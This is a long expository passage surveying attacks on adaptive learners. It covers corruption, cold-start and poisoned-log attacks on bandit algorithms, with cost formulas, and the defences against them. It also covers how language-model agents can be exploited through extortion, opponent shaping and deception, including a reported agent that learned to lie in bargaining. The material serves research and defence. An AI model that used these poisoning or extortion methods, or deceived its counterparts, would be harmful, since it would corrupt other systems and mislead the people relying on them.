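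UCB is still vulnerable even though it can return to an option that did badly at first. Lykouris and colleagues proved that every algorithm whose regret on honest data grows only as fast as log T has a related weakness. Such an algorithm can try an apparently worse ad only about log T / Δ² times, where Δ is the difference between the click rates. A long run must therefore contain long stretches in which the algorithm hardly tries that ad. An attacker who corrupts the rounds before such a stretch can make the better ad look worse, and the algorithm will take a long time to correct the error.

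Algorithms designed for a fully hostile opponent, such as the Exp3 method from the poker experiments, resist this trick, but they learn more slowly when most of the data is uncorrupted.

Experiments also suggest that early corruption is especially harmful. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) tested algorithms that choose a ranked list of items to show. It compared attacks at regular intervals with attacks that corrupted the same number of rounds at the start. The early attacks had a large effect on most of the algorithms, although the paper's two robust methods still performed best.

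### A cold start without any clicks

An attacker can do harm by making every ad look equally bad. *Bandits with adversarial scaling* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2020) describes a cold-start attack in which no ad gets any clicks for an initial period and all later data is genuine. An advertiser could do this with bots that view pages without clicking on anything. This makes the algorithm explore for longer, so it shows the advertiser's own ad more often.

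In their model, the chance of a click is q × θ, where θ is the quality of the ad and q is how inclined the visitor is to click. The attack sets q to zero for the first t₀ rounds. These rounds contain no information about which ad is better, but most algorithms count them as if they did.

For algorithms that use confidence intervals, the empty rounds lower every ad's average and shrink the difference between the averages. In the two-ad example, if the run begins with 100,000 empty rounds, active arm elimination needs about 5,860 real showings of each ad to separate them, instead of 614. This number grows roughly with the square root of t₀, so a long enough cold start can prolong exploration indefinitely.

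Some relatives of Exp3 reduce their learning rate in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. After ten million empty rounds, such an algorithm begins its real learning with steps about 3,200 times smaller than in the first round. Lykouris and colleagues tested two of these algorithms, EXP3++ and a Tsallis-entropy method with optimal guarantees for both honest and hostile data. Ten million empty rounds severely harmed both, as well as UCB, active arm elimination and Thompson sampling.

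Thompson sampling is vulnerable to much shorter attacks. It did far better than every other algorithm in the study on ordinary data with click rates of 0.5 and 0.8. But when Lykouris and colleagues put 25 empty rounds before 30,000 honest ones, the damage lasted a long time.

A rough calculation shows why so few rounds can matter. After 25 empty rounds, each of the two ads has been shown 12 or 13 times without a click, so an ad's distribution might be Beta(1, 14). Suppose the worse ad gets some clicks first and its estimate climbs to about 0.5. A draw for the better ad exceeds 0.5 only about once in 16,000 rounds, whereas a draw from the original Beta(1, 1) would do so half the time. If the algorithm shows the better ad and gets a click, the chance rises only to about one in 2,000. The algorithm can therefore spend much of the 30,000 rounds on the worse ad.

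These results come from simulations. Early observations can also be misleading without an adversary. Lykouris and colleagues point out that people may ignore a new product at first only because it isn't well established.

### Fake records inserted before deployment

Companies often give a bandit algorithm a warm start by initializing it with records of past choices and results. Genuine records shorten the early learning period. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if an attacker adds fake records.

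The attacker in this paper can act only before deployment. They see the genuine log, know which algorithm the company uses and how many rounds it will run, and can add records but not change existing ones. Each fake result must be a valid value, such as a click or a rating from one to five stars. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose one promoted option in nearly every round, using as few fake records as possible.

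Most earlier attacks on bandit algorithms made the rivals of the attacker's preferred option look bad. Zeng and colleagues note that real manipulation often promotes the attacker's own product instead. They cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

Against UCB, their attacker uses fake successes to raise the promoted option's average and fake failures to lower each rival's. The fake failures also narrow each rival's confidence interval, so UCB does not try it again. If the promoted option is reasonably good, its genuine results keep its average up, and the attacker needs only about K log T fake records, where K is the number of options.

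A nearly worthless option is harder to promote, because genuine results keep pulling its average towards zero. To keep that average above some level ρ for the whole run, the attacker needs about ρT fake successes. Each rival needs enough fake failures for the upper end of its interval to stay below about ρ. With results between 0 and 1, the total is roughly

cost ≈ ρT + (K − 1) × 9σ² ln T / ρ²

where σ measures how noisy the results are. Raising ρ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. At the cheapest ρ, the total is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), and two-thirds of the fake records promote the attacker's option. Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack of this kind that makes UCB choose the promoted option in every round can be substantially cheaper when T is large.

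For ten options, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, with about 82,000 successes for the promoted option and about 4,600 failures for each of its nine rivals. For a billion rounds, the total rises to about 14 million, but the attacker's share of all rounds falls from 12.4% to 1.4%.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They counted four stars or more as a success and used each film's share of successes as its true rate. The promoted film, *Glitter*, had 11 successes in 669 ratings, the lowest rate above zero. Its rivals were the most-rated films. After the attack, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round of every run. For comparison, they tested an attacker who intervened during the run and turned every rival's result into a failure. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose other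 films almost half the time, and each of those choices required the attacker to intervene again.

In a similar test, Thompson sampling also recommended *Glitter* in every round after deployment. Zeng and colleagues also attacked ε-greedy, which usually chooses the option with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. The attack controlled every choice except the random ones.

The starting log in the tests held only 50 genuine ratings, five for each of ten films, alongside about 124,000 fake ones. An operator could hardly fail to notice that many. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small genuine log and a learner that trusts all of it. A larger genuine log would make the averages harder to move, but it would also make UCB explore less, so it isn't obvious whether the attack would need more fake data overall.

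### Learning rates and the best time to attack

The start isn't always the best time to attack an algorithm that learns from a stream of data. Wang and Chaudhuri trained simple classifiers, including a spam filter, on streams of 400 examples with three learning rates. The first decayed fast, in proportion to 1/t, so the last step was 1/400 as large as the first step. The second decayed slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, so the last step was 1/20 as large. The third was constant.

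Attacks did the most harm when the learning rate decayed quickly, and the earliest examples were then the best target. With the other two rates, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did better to target the last examples, probably because later honest examples would have partly undone an earlier attack. An attacker who wanted to cause errors throughout the run usually did better to start early, although one method spread its changes more widely on the image datasets.

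Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of the classifiers from the second half of the steps so far, so that no small group of examples has too much influence. They didn't test this defence.

Their attacker knew the whole data stream in advance. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) dropped that assumption. In this paper, the attacker altered the labels on incoming data, starting only after the model had finished learning from unaltered data. The model kept a constant learning rate, so it could still change. An attacker who planned one step ahead could do about as well as one who knew all the future data.

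When an attacker alters the labels, a simple linear model trained on large batches of data settles at a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the way from the correct model to the one the attacker wants, where c is the cost to the attacker of altering labels. If the attacker wants every label reversed, accuracy collapses once c falls below 1, because the model is then more than halfway to the attacker's target. The attacker has to keep altering labels to hold the model there, whereas an algorithm that has dropped its best option stays wrong without further interference.

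### Widening the intervals

Lykouris and colleagues' simplest defence, from their 2018 paper, is to allow for a certain amount of corruption. Let C be the total corruption, counting the largest change to any option's result in each round. Corruption of C can move an average of n results by at most C/n, so they add that amount to the interval:

width = √(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

Here δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. With these intervals, the algorithm keeps the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, and its regret is at most of order

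Σ (ln(KT/δ) + C) / Δ

where the sum covers all the other options and Δ is how far each falls short of the best.

In the two-ad example, allowing for C = 180 prevents an attacker who suppresses 180 clicks from eliminating the better ad, so the site loses about 960 clicks instead of 300,000. But the wider intervals slow the algorithm down even when nobody attacks. It needs about 2,420 showings of each ad instead of 614, which raises the loss from about 184 clicks to 730.

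The operator also has to guess C in advance. To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm and pick one at random in each round. Copies with a lower chance of being picked learn more slowly but receive less corrupted data. A copy picked with probability 1/256 would receive, on average, less than one of the 180 suppressed clicks. When a slower copy drops an option, the faster ones drop it too, so the more reliable copies eventually correct the others. But the regret bound is much looser, because it multiplies C by K and by logarithmic factors.

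Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the regret caused by corruption with the BARBAR algorithm, which never drops an option permanently. It works in increasingly long periods and tries every option in each, with fewer trials for those that did badly in the previous period. It ignores results from before that period. Corruption adds only on the order of KC to its regret, even if the operator doesn't know C. This kind of additive bound is now the standard benchmark for robust bandit algorithms, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

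No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose one option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and an attacker swaps their results in a random half of the first 2C rounds. The options look identical during those rounds, so the learner can only guess, and it loses about C on average.

### Counting reward instead of rounds

Wider intervals address changes to particular results, but a cold start can include any number of empty rounds. In their 2020 paper, Lykouris and colleagues therefore changed how the elimination algorithm measures its progress. Instead of counting rounds, it counts S, the total reward it has received. It drops an ad when

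clicks on that ad + margin(S) < clicks on the leading ad

The margin grows roughly with the square root of S. Empty rounds don't affect the comparison, because they change neither the click counts nor S. The algorithm also chooses at random among the remaining ads, because an attacker who could predict its choices might empty only the rounds in which it chose the best ad. However long the cold start lasts, the algorithm's regret is at most of order Σ k log(kT)/Δ, where k is the number of ads.

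This version is slow on ordinary data. With the constants in the proof, it takes about 13,600 real rounds to drop the worse of the two ads in the example, while ordinary elimination takes about 1,200. Even after 100,000 empty rounds, ordinary elimination takes only about 11,700 real rounds, so this version would help only against a longer cold start.

BROAD, an existing algorithm, looks like a better choice. It adjusts its learning rate according to the rewards it sees rather than the number of rounds, and Lykouris and colleagues proved that it also withstands a cold start. On ordinary data it did about as well as UCB. Both of the algorithms that withstand a cold start also coped well with very low click rates, such as 0.005 and 0.001, which slowed UCB down.

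### Restarting at doubling intervals

If an attacker can corrupt only an initial stretch of rounds, the algorithm can recover by periodically starting over, even if it doesn't know how long that stretch is. Gupta and colleagues restart active arm elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, discarding all earlier data each time. If the corruption ends by round C, the next restart comes no later than round 2C, and the algorithm uses only uncorrupted data from then on. The regret is at most of order C + Σ 1/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

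The algorithm has to learn which ad is better after every restart, though. Over a million rounds, this costs about 2,000 clicks in the two-ad example:

| Version of active arm elimination | Clicks lost without an attack | Clicks lost if an attacker suppresses the first 180 clicks on the better ad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals | 184 | about 300,000 |
| Intervals widened for C = 180 | about 730 | about 960 |
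| Restarts at doubling intervals | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

Restarts don't require a guess about C, but they're safe only if the attacker is confined to the beginning of the run, because each restart creates another early period that an attacker could exploit.

A restart could also help against a poisoned log, which is a kind of initial stretch, but it would discard the genuine records along with the fake ones. Widening the intervals would help little. In the MovieLens example, the intervals would have to allow for about 82,000 fake results on one film, and with ten films they would still overlap after a million rounds. Zeng and colleagues leave open how well a company could do by discounting, filtering or auditing the log instead.

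## Agents that learn about an opponent in context

A sequence model, such as a language model, adapts to an opponent through in-context learning, predicting what should come next from the history of play so far. It has no explicit rule for this learning, unlike a bandit algorithm, which uses one to update its estimates.

### Inference over possible opponents

Researchers often describe this as Bayesian inference. In training, the model plays many kinds of opponent, and how often it plays each kind acts as a prior. The history of a new match then makes some kinds more probable and others less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, calls this inference "amortized" because the model learns the computationally intensive part once, in training, and reuses it in every match. The model's weights produce roughly the predictions that a list of opponents with probabilities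 attached would give, although the model doesn't store such a list.

Suppose there are only two types of opponent. A friendly one cooperates in 80% of rounds and a hostile one in 40%. In each round, the agent can trust the opponent, which earns 1 point if the opponent cooperates and loses 2 if it defects, or stay out and score nothing. It sees the opponent's move either way. Trusting pays on average if the odds that the opponent is friendly are better than 2 to 1. After each move, Bayes' rule gives

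new odds = old odds × (probability of the move if friendly / probability of the move if hostile)

A cooperative move therefore doubles the odds (0.8/0.4), and a defection divides them by three (0.2/0.6).

An agent that met mostly friendly opponents in training might start with odds of 9 to 1 that a new opponent is friendly. It trusts every new opponent in the first round because it has only this prior to go on. One defection lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so it trusts again, but a second makes it stop. A hostile opponent also cooperates sometimes, so the agent takes about five rounds on average to stop trusting it. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 takes about eleven, while one that starts at even odds doesn't trust a new opponent at all. The opponent can also prolong the agent's trust by cooperating at first. Two cooperative moves raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, and the agent then stops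 trusting only after three defections in a row.

The prior matters less as the history grows. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability left on the wrong types shrinks exponentially with the length of the history. The rate depends on how much each observation helps to tell the types apart, so similar opponents take longer to distinguish. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), the rate also depends on the training distribution, and the paper's proof requires that distribution to give the true task some weight. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent unlike any in training, and the model may settle on whichever familiar type looks most similar.

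### Testing language models against Bayes' rule

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared three open-weight language models with this ideal. In one of their games, they told the model how often each of two types of opponent chose each action, then had it play against one of them. To find out what the model had inferred, they trained linear classifiers to predict the opponent's type from the model's internal activity.

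In Llama 3.1 70B, these estimates at first changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later the changes were too small, and by round 10 the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. A Bayesian learner would multiply the odds by the same factor for a defection in round 10 as for one in round 1. An opponent that cooperates at first and defects later would benefit from the smaller updates.

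The opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to decode from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could cooperate at first to anchor the model, defect in the middle, and cooperate again near the end. They didn't test this, and a move that is easy to decode doesn't necessarily have much influence on what the model does.

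The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of games, the best response to the opponent strategy decoded from a model's internal activity would have scored higher than the model's own play. Some of an agent's early mistakes may therefore have little to do with a lack of data, and more rounds won't necessarily correct them.

### How quickly agents adjust

One way to measure how a trained agent plays before it has adapted to an opponent is to hide earlier hands from it, so that it plays every hand as if it were the first. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports such a test in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Against opponents from outside its training pool, the agent won 1.16 betting units per hand when it could read earlier hands and about 0.52 when it couldn't. More than half of its winnings therefore came from what it had learned about the opponent. The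 paper's test on Kuhn poker also shows that a single hand of that game reveals little about an opponent's style.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tracked estimates of the opponent game by game. Their system gives a language model an approximate equilibrium strategy as a starting point, together with probabilities for six styles of opponent. A separate statistical routine starts with equal probabilities and updates them after each game, putting 85% of the weight on the whole history and 15% on the last ten games. How quickly the system adjusts therefore depends on this routine as well as on the language model.

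In matches of 30 games, the probabilities usually concentrated on one style within the first 15. In Goofspiel, where players bid numbered cards for prizes, the system identified every style correctly within the first ten games. Each bid is public and reveals a lot about the bidder's style.

It did less well in Liar's Dice, where players make claims about hidden dice and can challenge each other's claims. It consistently mistook a conservative opponent for a random one and earned less as a result. It also misidentified an aggressive opponent. A wrong identification lowers the agent's winnings only if the two types call for different responses. In Leduc, for example, it mistook a wildly aggressive opponent for a moderately aggressive one but still won a lot, because much the same play works against both.

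Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style halfway through matches of 40 games. In Goofspiel, the full system won 236 points after the change, compared with 46 for a version that didn't give recent games extra weight. But that version had done worse before the change too, winning 11 points to the full system's 62, so a quicker response to the change can't explain the whole difference. In Leduc, the two versions won almost the same amount after the change, 19 for the full system and 17 for the other.

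Few studies compare these agents with people. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had ten people and a language model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. When the opponent switched strategy partway through, the model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust and the people took 5.4. But Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. The study is weak evidence either way, because it had only ten human players and its introduction contradicts its results.

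Some newer tests make adjustment easier than it would be in practice. In *Game Arena* (2026), each pair of language models plays 20,000 hands of poker against each other. The models can read all the earlier hands in the current batch. To speed up opponent modelling, the organisers also show them both players' cards after every hand, even if someone folded. In ordinary poker, where a fold hides the cards, the same models would probably adjust more slowly.

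### Wrong conclusions that persist

More history doesn't always help. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents with fixed strategies, seeing only the last ten rounds each time. At the end of its reasoning in each round, the researchers measured the probability it gave to the opponent's true strategy:

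| Opponent | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Chooses at random | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The best response is to cooperate, but the model often defected, and tit-for-tat then defected in return. As mutual defections filled the record, the opponent looked more and more like one that always defects. The model's own early moves had produced this misleading record, without any deception by the opponent. The model responded by defecting more often, going from 55% of the time in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

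Longer reasoning didn't prevent this mistake. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. It also wrote down doubts less often as the match went on, whether or not it was right. Not every low probability is an error, because ten rounds of mutual defection fit several strategies equally well. The model is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may recover better.

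An agent's first move can have lasting effects in other games too. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes language models that act as firms and choose how much to produce. When told to maximise profit over many rounds, the models changed their output very slowly, and their behaviour depended on a random first choice.

### How a new agent learned to extort an adaptive one

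An agent that adjusts quickly and correctly can still be exploited. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1.

Their agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, but they also adapted by reading the history. The first agent trained only against simple opponents. Each opponent was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, but it learned to work this out during the match and quickly moved to the best response.

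Weis and colleagues then froze this agent's weights, so that it could adapt only within a match, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the benefit.

For example, with these payoffs an extorter could cooperate 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after a round in which only the other player cooperated, 30% after a round in which only the extorter cooperated, and never after mutual defection. If the other player always defects, both soon earn nothing. If the other player always cooperates, the extorter defects in two rounds out of seven and earns an average of 1.29 points per round, and the other player earns 0.43. An agent looking for its best response will therefore cooperate, and the extorter will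 earn three times as much as the agent does.

The frozen agent gave in to this kind of pressure. With the main training method, in which agents use a learned model to simulate the next 15 rounds before they act, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent got. With a more standard method, advantage actor-critic, the extorter earned about 1.25.

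When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, they became more cooperative, both within matches and over training. This depended on their ability to adapt. Two players that rigidly followed the rule in the example would end up in permanent mutual defection, since they cannot each earn three times as much as the other unless both earn nothing. With the standard training method, cooperation was less stable, and in some runs the agents went back to defecting.

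Weis and colleagues also trained agents from scratch in a mixed pool, where each played half its matches against another learning agent and half against the simple random opponents. These agents ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods. Agents trained without the simple opponents ended in mutual defection, apparently because they had no reason to learn to adapt. So did agents that knew from the start whom they were facing. Knowing the opponent removes the early window in which an agent must identify it, but in this experiment it left both players worse off.

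### Shaping an opponent that updates its weights

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied a slower kind of adaptation. Two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, played repeated games in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after each episode to increase its winnings. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for moves that changed how the learner would play later. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

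| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

(The figures are average points per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but it learned to play in a way that earned less. Early in training, the shaper cooperated often. It then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The shaper also exploited learners that were initially inclined to defect, but only after a longer period of cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play wasn't enough to produce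 the same effect.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets less than one who hunts a hare. Two ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

All these results come from one small model choosing between two fixed moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape, and whether conversation would change the outcome.

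### Why faster learning helps against only one kind of opponent

These experiments involve two different ways to profit from an adaptive agent. An opponent can take advantage of the period before the agent has adjusted, or it can steer the adjustment itself. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, suppose that one opponent defects in every round against an agent that cooperates until it learns better. A second opponent uses the extortion rule above against an agent that defects until it learns that cooperation pays. Over 100 rounds, the opponents earn roughly:

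| Opponent | If the agent adapts after 50 rounds | If the agent adapts after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 100 | 10 |
| Extorts | 64 | 122 |

Faster learning removes most of the first opponent's profit but nearly doubles the extorter's. The agent's own total against the extorter also rises, from about 21 to 41, so giving in is the right choice if the extorter will never change. The agent's total is low only compared with the 100 points it would have earned through mutual cooperation.

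The way an agent learns can limit what an opponent gains by steering it. The Stackelberg value is the most an opponent could earn per round by committing to a strategy in advance against someone who plays the best response to it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent can't do noticeably better than this in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing one of its choices with another, such as playing paper every time it played rock. If the learner has only two options, low ordinary regret is enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary, because any learner without it can be exploited in some game, where the opponent's total gain beyond the Stackelberg value keeps growing with the number of rounds.

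In matching pennies, the Stackelberg value is zero, so a learner with low regret would lose almost nothing per round in a long match. The learner that Garcia Segura and colleagues tested lost nearly one point per round, so its way of updating evidently did not produce low regret.

The same protection has a drawback in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does in that round, so a learner's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperates. A learner with low regret soon stops cooperating. Nobody can extort it, but it also loses the benefits of lasting cooperation, because regret doesn't measure how the learner's moves affect what the opponent does next.

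Some agents have weaknesses that don't depend on learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargaining game in which a trained agent learned to lie about which player had the more valuable role. In the paper's sample conversations, fixed models, including GPT-5 nano, accepted the lie. Developers can search for such weaknesses before they deploy an agent. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) proposes searching with opponents that improve over repeated play, guided only by how much they earn, in games such as auctions and bilateral trade. Because these opponents adapt to the agent's responses, the search could also uncover predictable patterns in how the agent adapts, which a fixed set of test opponents would miss.

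### Changing strategy only after a measured gain

An agent can also avoid reacting to weak evidence by testing each change before adopting it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, built a system called OASE for language-model agents that keep their strategies as written notes. In each generation, an editing model proposes four revisions of an agent's notes. OASE compares each revision with the current notes in 64 paired simulations, where both versions face the same random events and the same past versions of the opponents. It considers a revision only if the average gain is at least 0.005. If no revision meets that threshold, it keeps the current notes.

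Pairing the simulations makes small gains easier to detect, because both versions face the same random events. In an auction experiment, pairing halved the variance of the estimated gain.

Zhang and colleagues ran groups of four agents for 15 generations and compared OASE with agents that revised their notes after each generation without a test. In the auction, each bidder knew only what the item was worth to them, and the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. In equilibrium, each bidder bids 75% of that value. In the second game, firms with private costs chose how much to produce.

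| Measure | OASE | Revision without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: changes adopted per generation by the four agents | 0.78 | 3.98 |
| Auction: final distance from equilibrium | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Production: changes adopted per generation by the four agents | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Production: final distance from equilibrium | 0.065 | 0.077 |

The OASE agents were also harder to exploit in the auction. A limited search for better responses to the final strategies found an average gain of 0.010 against them and 0.049 against the others. But Zhang and colleagues didn't run OASE without the acceptance test, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the test. In the auction, OASE mostly kept agents from drifting from a fairly good starting strategy, which would help less if that strategy were bad.

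The test also takes time to reflect a new opponent, because it samples opponents from the last eight generations. One generation after everyone else changes strategy, most of the simulations still use the old strategies. An agent may then reject a change it needs and take longer to adjust.

The acceptance test wouldn't stop extortion either. In the prisoner's dilemma example, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises the agent's own earnings from zero to 0.43 points per round. The gain is real and far above the threshold, so an agent that tested the change against the extorter would adopt it.

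## Buyers and rival firms that profit while an algorithm explores

Customers and competitors can profit while an algorithm is still exploring, without breaking any rule. A regular customer can turn down a fair price in the hope of a lower one. A rival firm can pick up the customers that another firm's experiments drive away.

### Refusing good prices at the start

*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of a bakery that buys milk from the same producer every day. For several days, the bakery bids less than the milk is worth to it and gets none. The producer may then lower the price, and the bakery can save more on later purchases than it lost by waiting.

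Suppose that a day's milk is worth $80 to the bakery. The producer's algorithm searches for this value between $0 and $100, always offering the midpoint of the remaining range. If the bakery buys, the algorithm discards the lower half of the range, and if the bakery refuses, it discards the upper half. Over ten days, an honest bakery and a strategic one would get these offers:

| Day | Offer to the honest bakery | Response | Offer to the strategic bakery | Response |
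|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | buys | $50.00 | refuses |
| 2 | $75.00 | buys | $25.00 | refuses |
| 3 | $87.50 | refuses | $12.50 | refuses |
| 4 | $81.25 | refuses | $6.25 | buys |
| 5 | $78.13 | buys | $9.38 | buys |
| 6 | $79.69 | buys | $10.94 | buys |
| 7 | $80.47 | refuses | $11.72 | buys |
| 8 | $80.08 | refuses | $12.11 | buys |
| 9 | $79.88 | buys | $12.30 | buys |
| 10 | $79.98 | buys | $12.40 | buys |

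The honest bakery pays $443 for six days' milk, leaving a surplus (the value of what it buys minus the price) of $37. The strategic bakery pays $75 for seven days' milk, leaving a surplus of $485. Three refusals give the largest surplus here, since two would give $465 and four would give $449.

### Strategic regret

Ordinary regret leaves out most of the producer's loss because it treats the buyer's answers as fixed. The strategic bakery refused every price of $12.50 or more, so the best fixed price in hindsight was just under $12.50. That price would have earned $125 over the ten days, only $50 more than the algorithm earned.

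Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proposed a different measure:

strategic regret = (revenue from the best fixed price with an honest buyer) − (revenue from a buyer who maximises their own surplus)

In the example, this is $800 − $75 = $725. Amin and colleagues had online advertising in mind, where many auctions have only one bidder. The seller's minimum price is then in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the same advertiser may buy thousands of times a day.

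They assume that the buyer knows the seller's algorithm, but a simple strategy works without that knowledge. If a buyer only accepts prices below some low level, any algorithm with low ordinary regret will end up charging less than that. The lower its regret, the sooner this happens, so faster learning helps the exploiter, as it did with extortion.

### Why the seller needs an impatient buyer

Amin and colleagues proved that a seller can avoid a lasting loss only if the buyer values future purchases less than present ones. Advertisers often do, since an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release. Let γ be what a dollar of surplus in the next round is worth to the buyer now. The buyer's horizon, roughly how many rounds ahead they care about, is

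T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

For every pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least T_γ/12 times the highest possible price, where T_γ is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all T rounds. With γ = 0.9, T_γ never exceeds 10. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, T_γ equals T. With a top price of $100, the seller then loses at least $8.33 per round on average to such a buyer, however long the two trade.

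The seller can still find out what such a patient buyer would pay by setting random prices that ignore past answers. The buyer has no reason to lie until the seller uses the answers to set prices. Amin and colleagues prove that the repeated sale is no better for the seller than a single auction in which the buyer can imitate someone with a lower value.

The paper's phased algorithm limits how much a buyer can gain by lying if the buyer values later purchases less than current ones. The phases last 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. In each phase, the algorithm first tries every price on a list a set number of times, then charges whichever price brought in the most for the rest of the phase. The buyer's answers in the second part don't affect any later price, so the buyer has no reason to lie. Lies in the first part can lower later prices, but the buyer has to pass up good purchases to tell them.

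With ten prices and a mid-range value for the algorithm's one parameter, a phase of 1,024 rounds has 320 test rounds. A phase of about a million rounds has about 10,000 test rounds. These are only 1% of the total, but there are enough of them that changing the result takes many lies. The long tests therefore make the estimates more accurate and discourage manipulation.

### Penalties for refusal

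Monotone, another algorithm from the same paper, is for a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at the highest price, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and stops cutting once the buyer accepts. With the recommended setting for 10,000 rounds, each cut is about 1%, so it takes 70 refusals to halve the price. Such slow cuts deter lying, but they also make the seller wait a long time to sell to an honest buyer with a low value.

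Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved that no algorithm of this type can keep its regret below the order of √T, even if the buyer is honest. Large price cuts may take the price well below what the buyer would have paid, while small ones leave the seller without a sale for many rounds.

Their alternative is a faster search with a penalty. When the buyer refuses a price, the seller keeps offering the same price until it has been on offer for r rounds, and only then lowers it. Suppose that the bakery has γ = 0.8 and gets an offer of $50. Buying at that price every day from now on is worth $30/(1 − 0.8) = $150 to it today. If it refuses, the price will eventually drop to $25 for good, which is worth $275 from the day the lower price starts. The value today depends on the wait:

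| Rounds at $50 before the price drops | Value of refusing | Value of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220 | $150 |
| 2 | $176 | $150 |
| 3 | $141 | $150 |

With r = 3, the bakery is better off buying. With γ = 0.99, the seller would need r = 61 to make buying the better choice. A buyer who doesn't discount the future could outwait any fixed penalty if the trading went on long enough.

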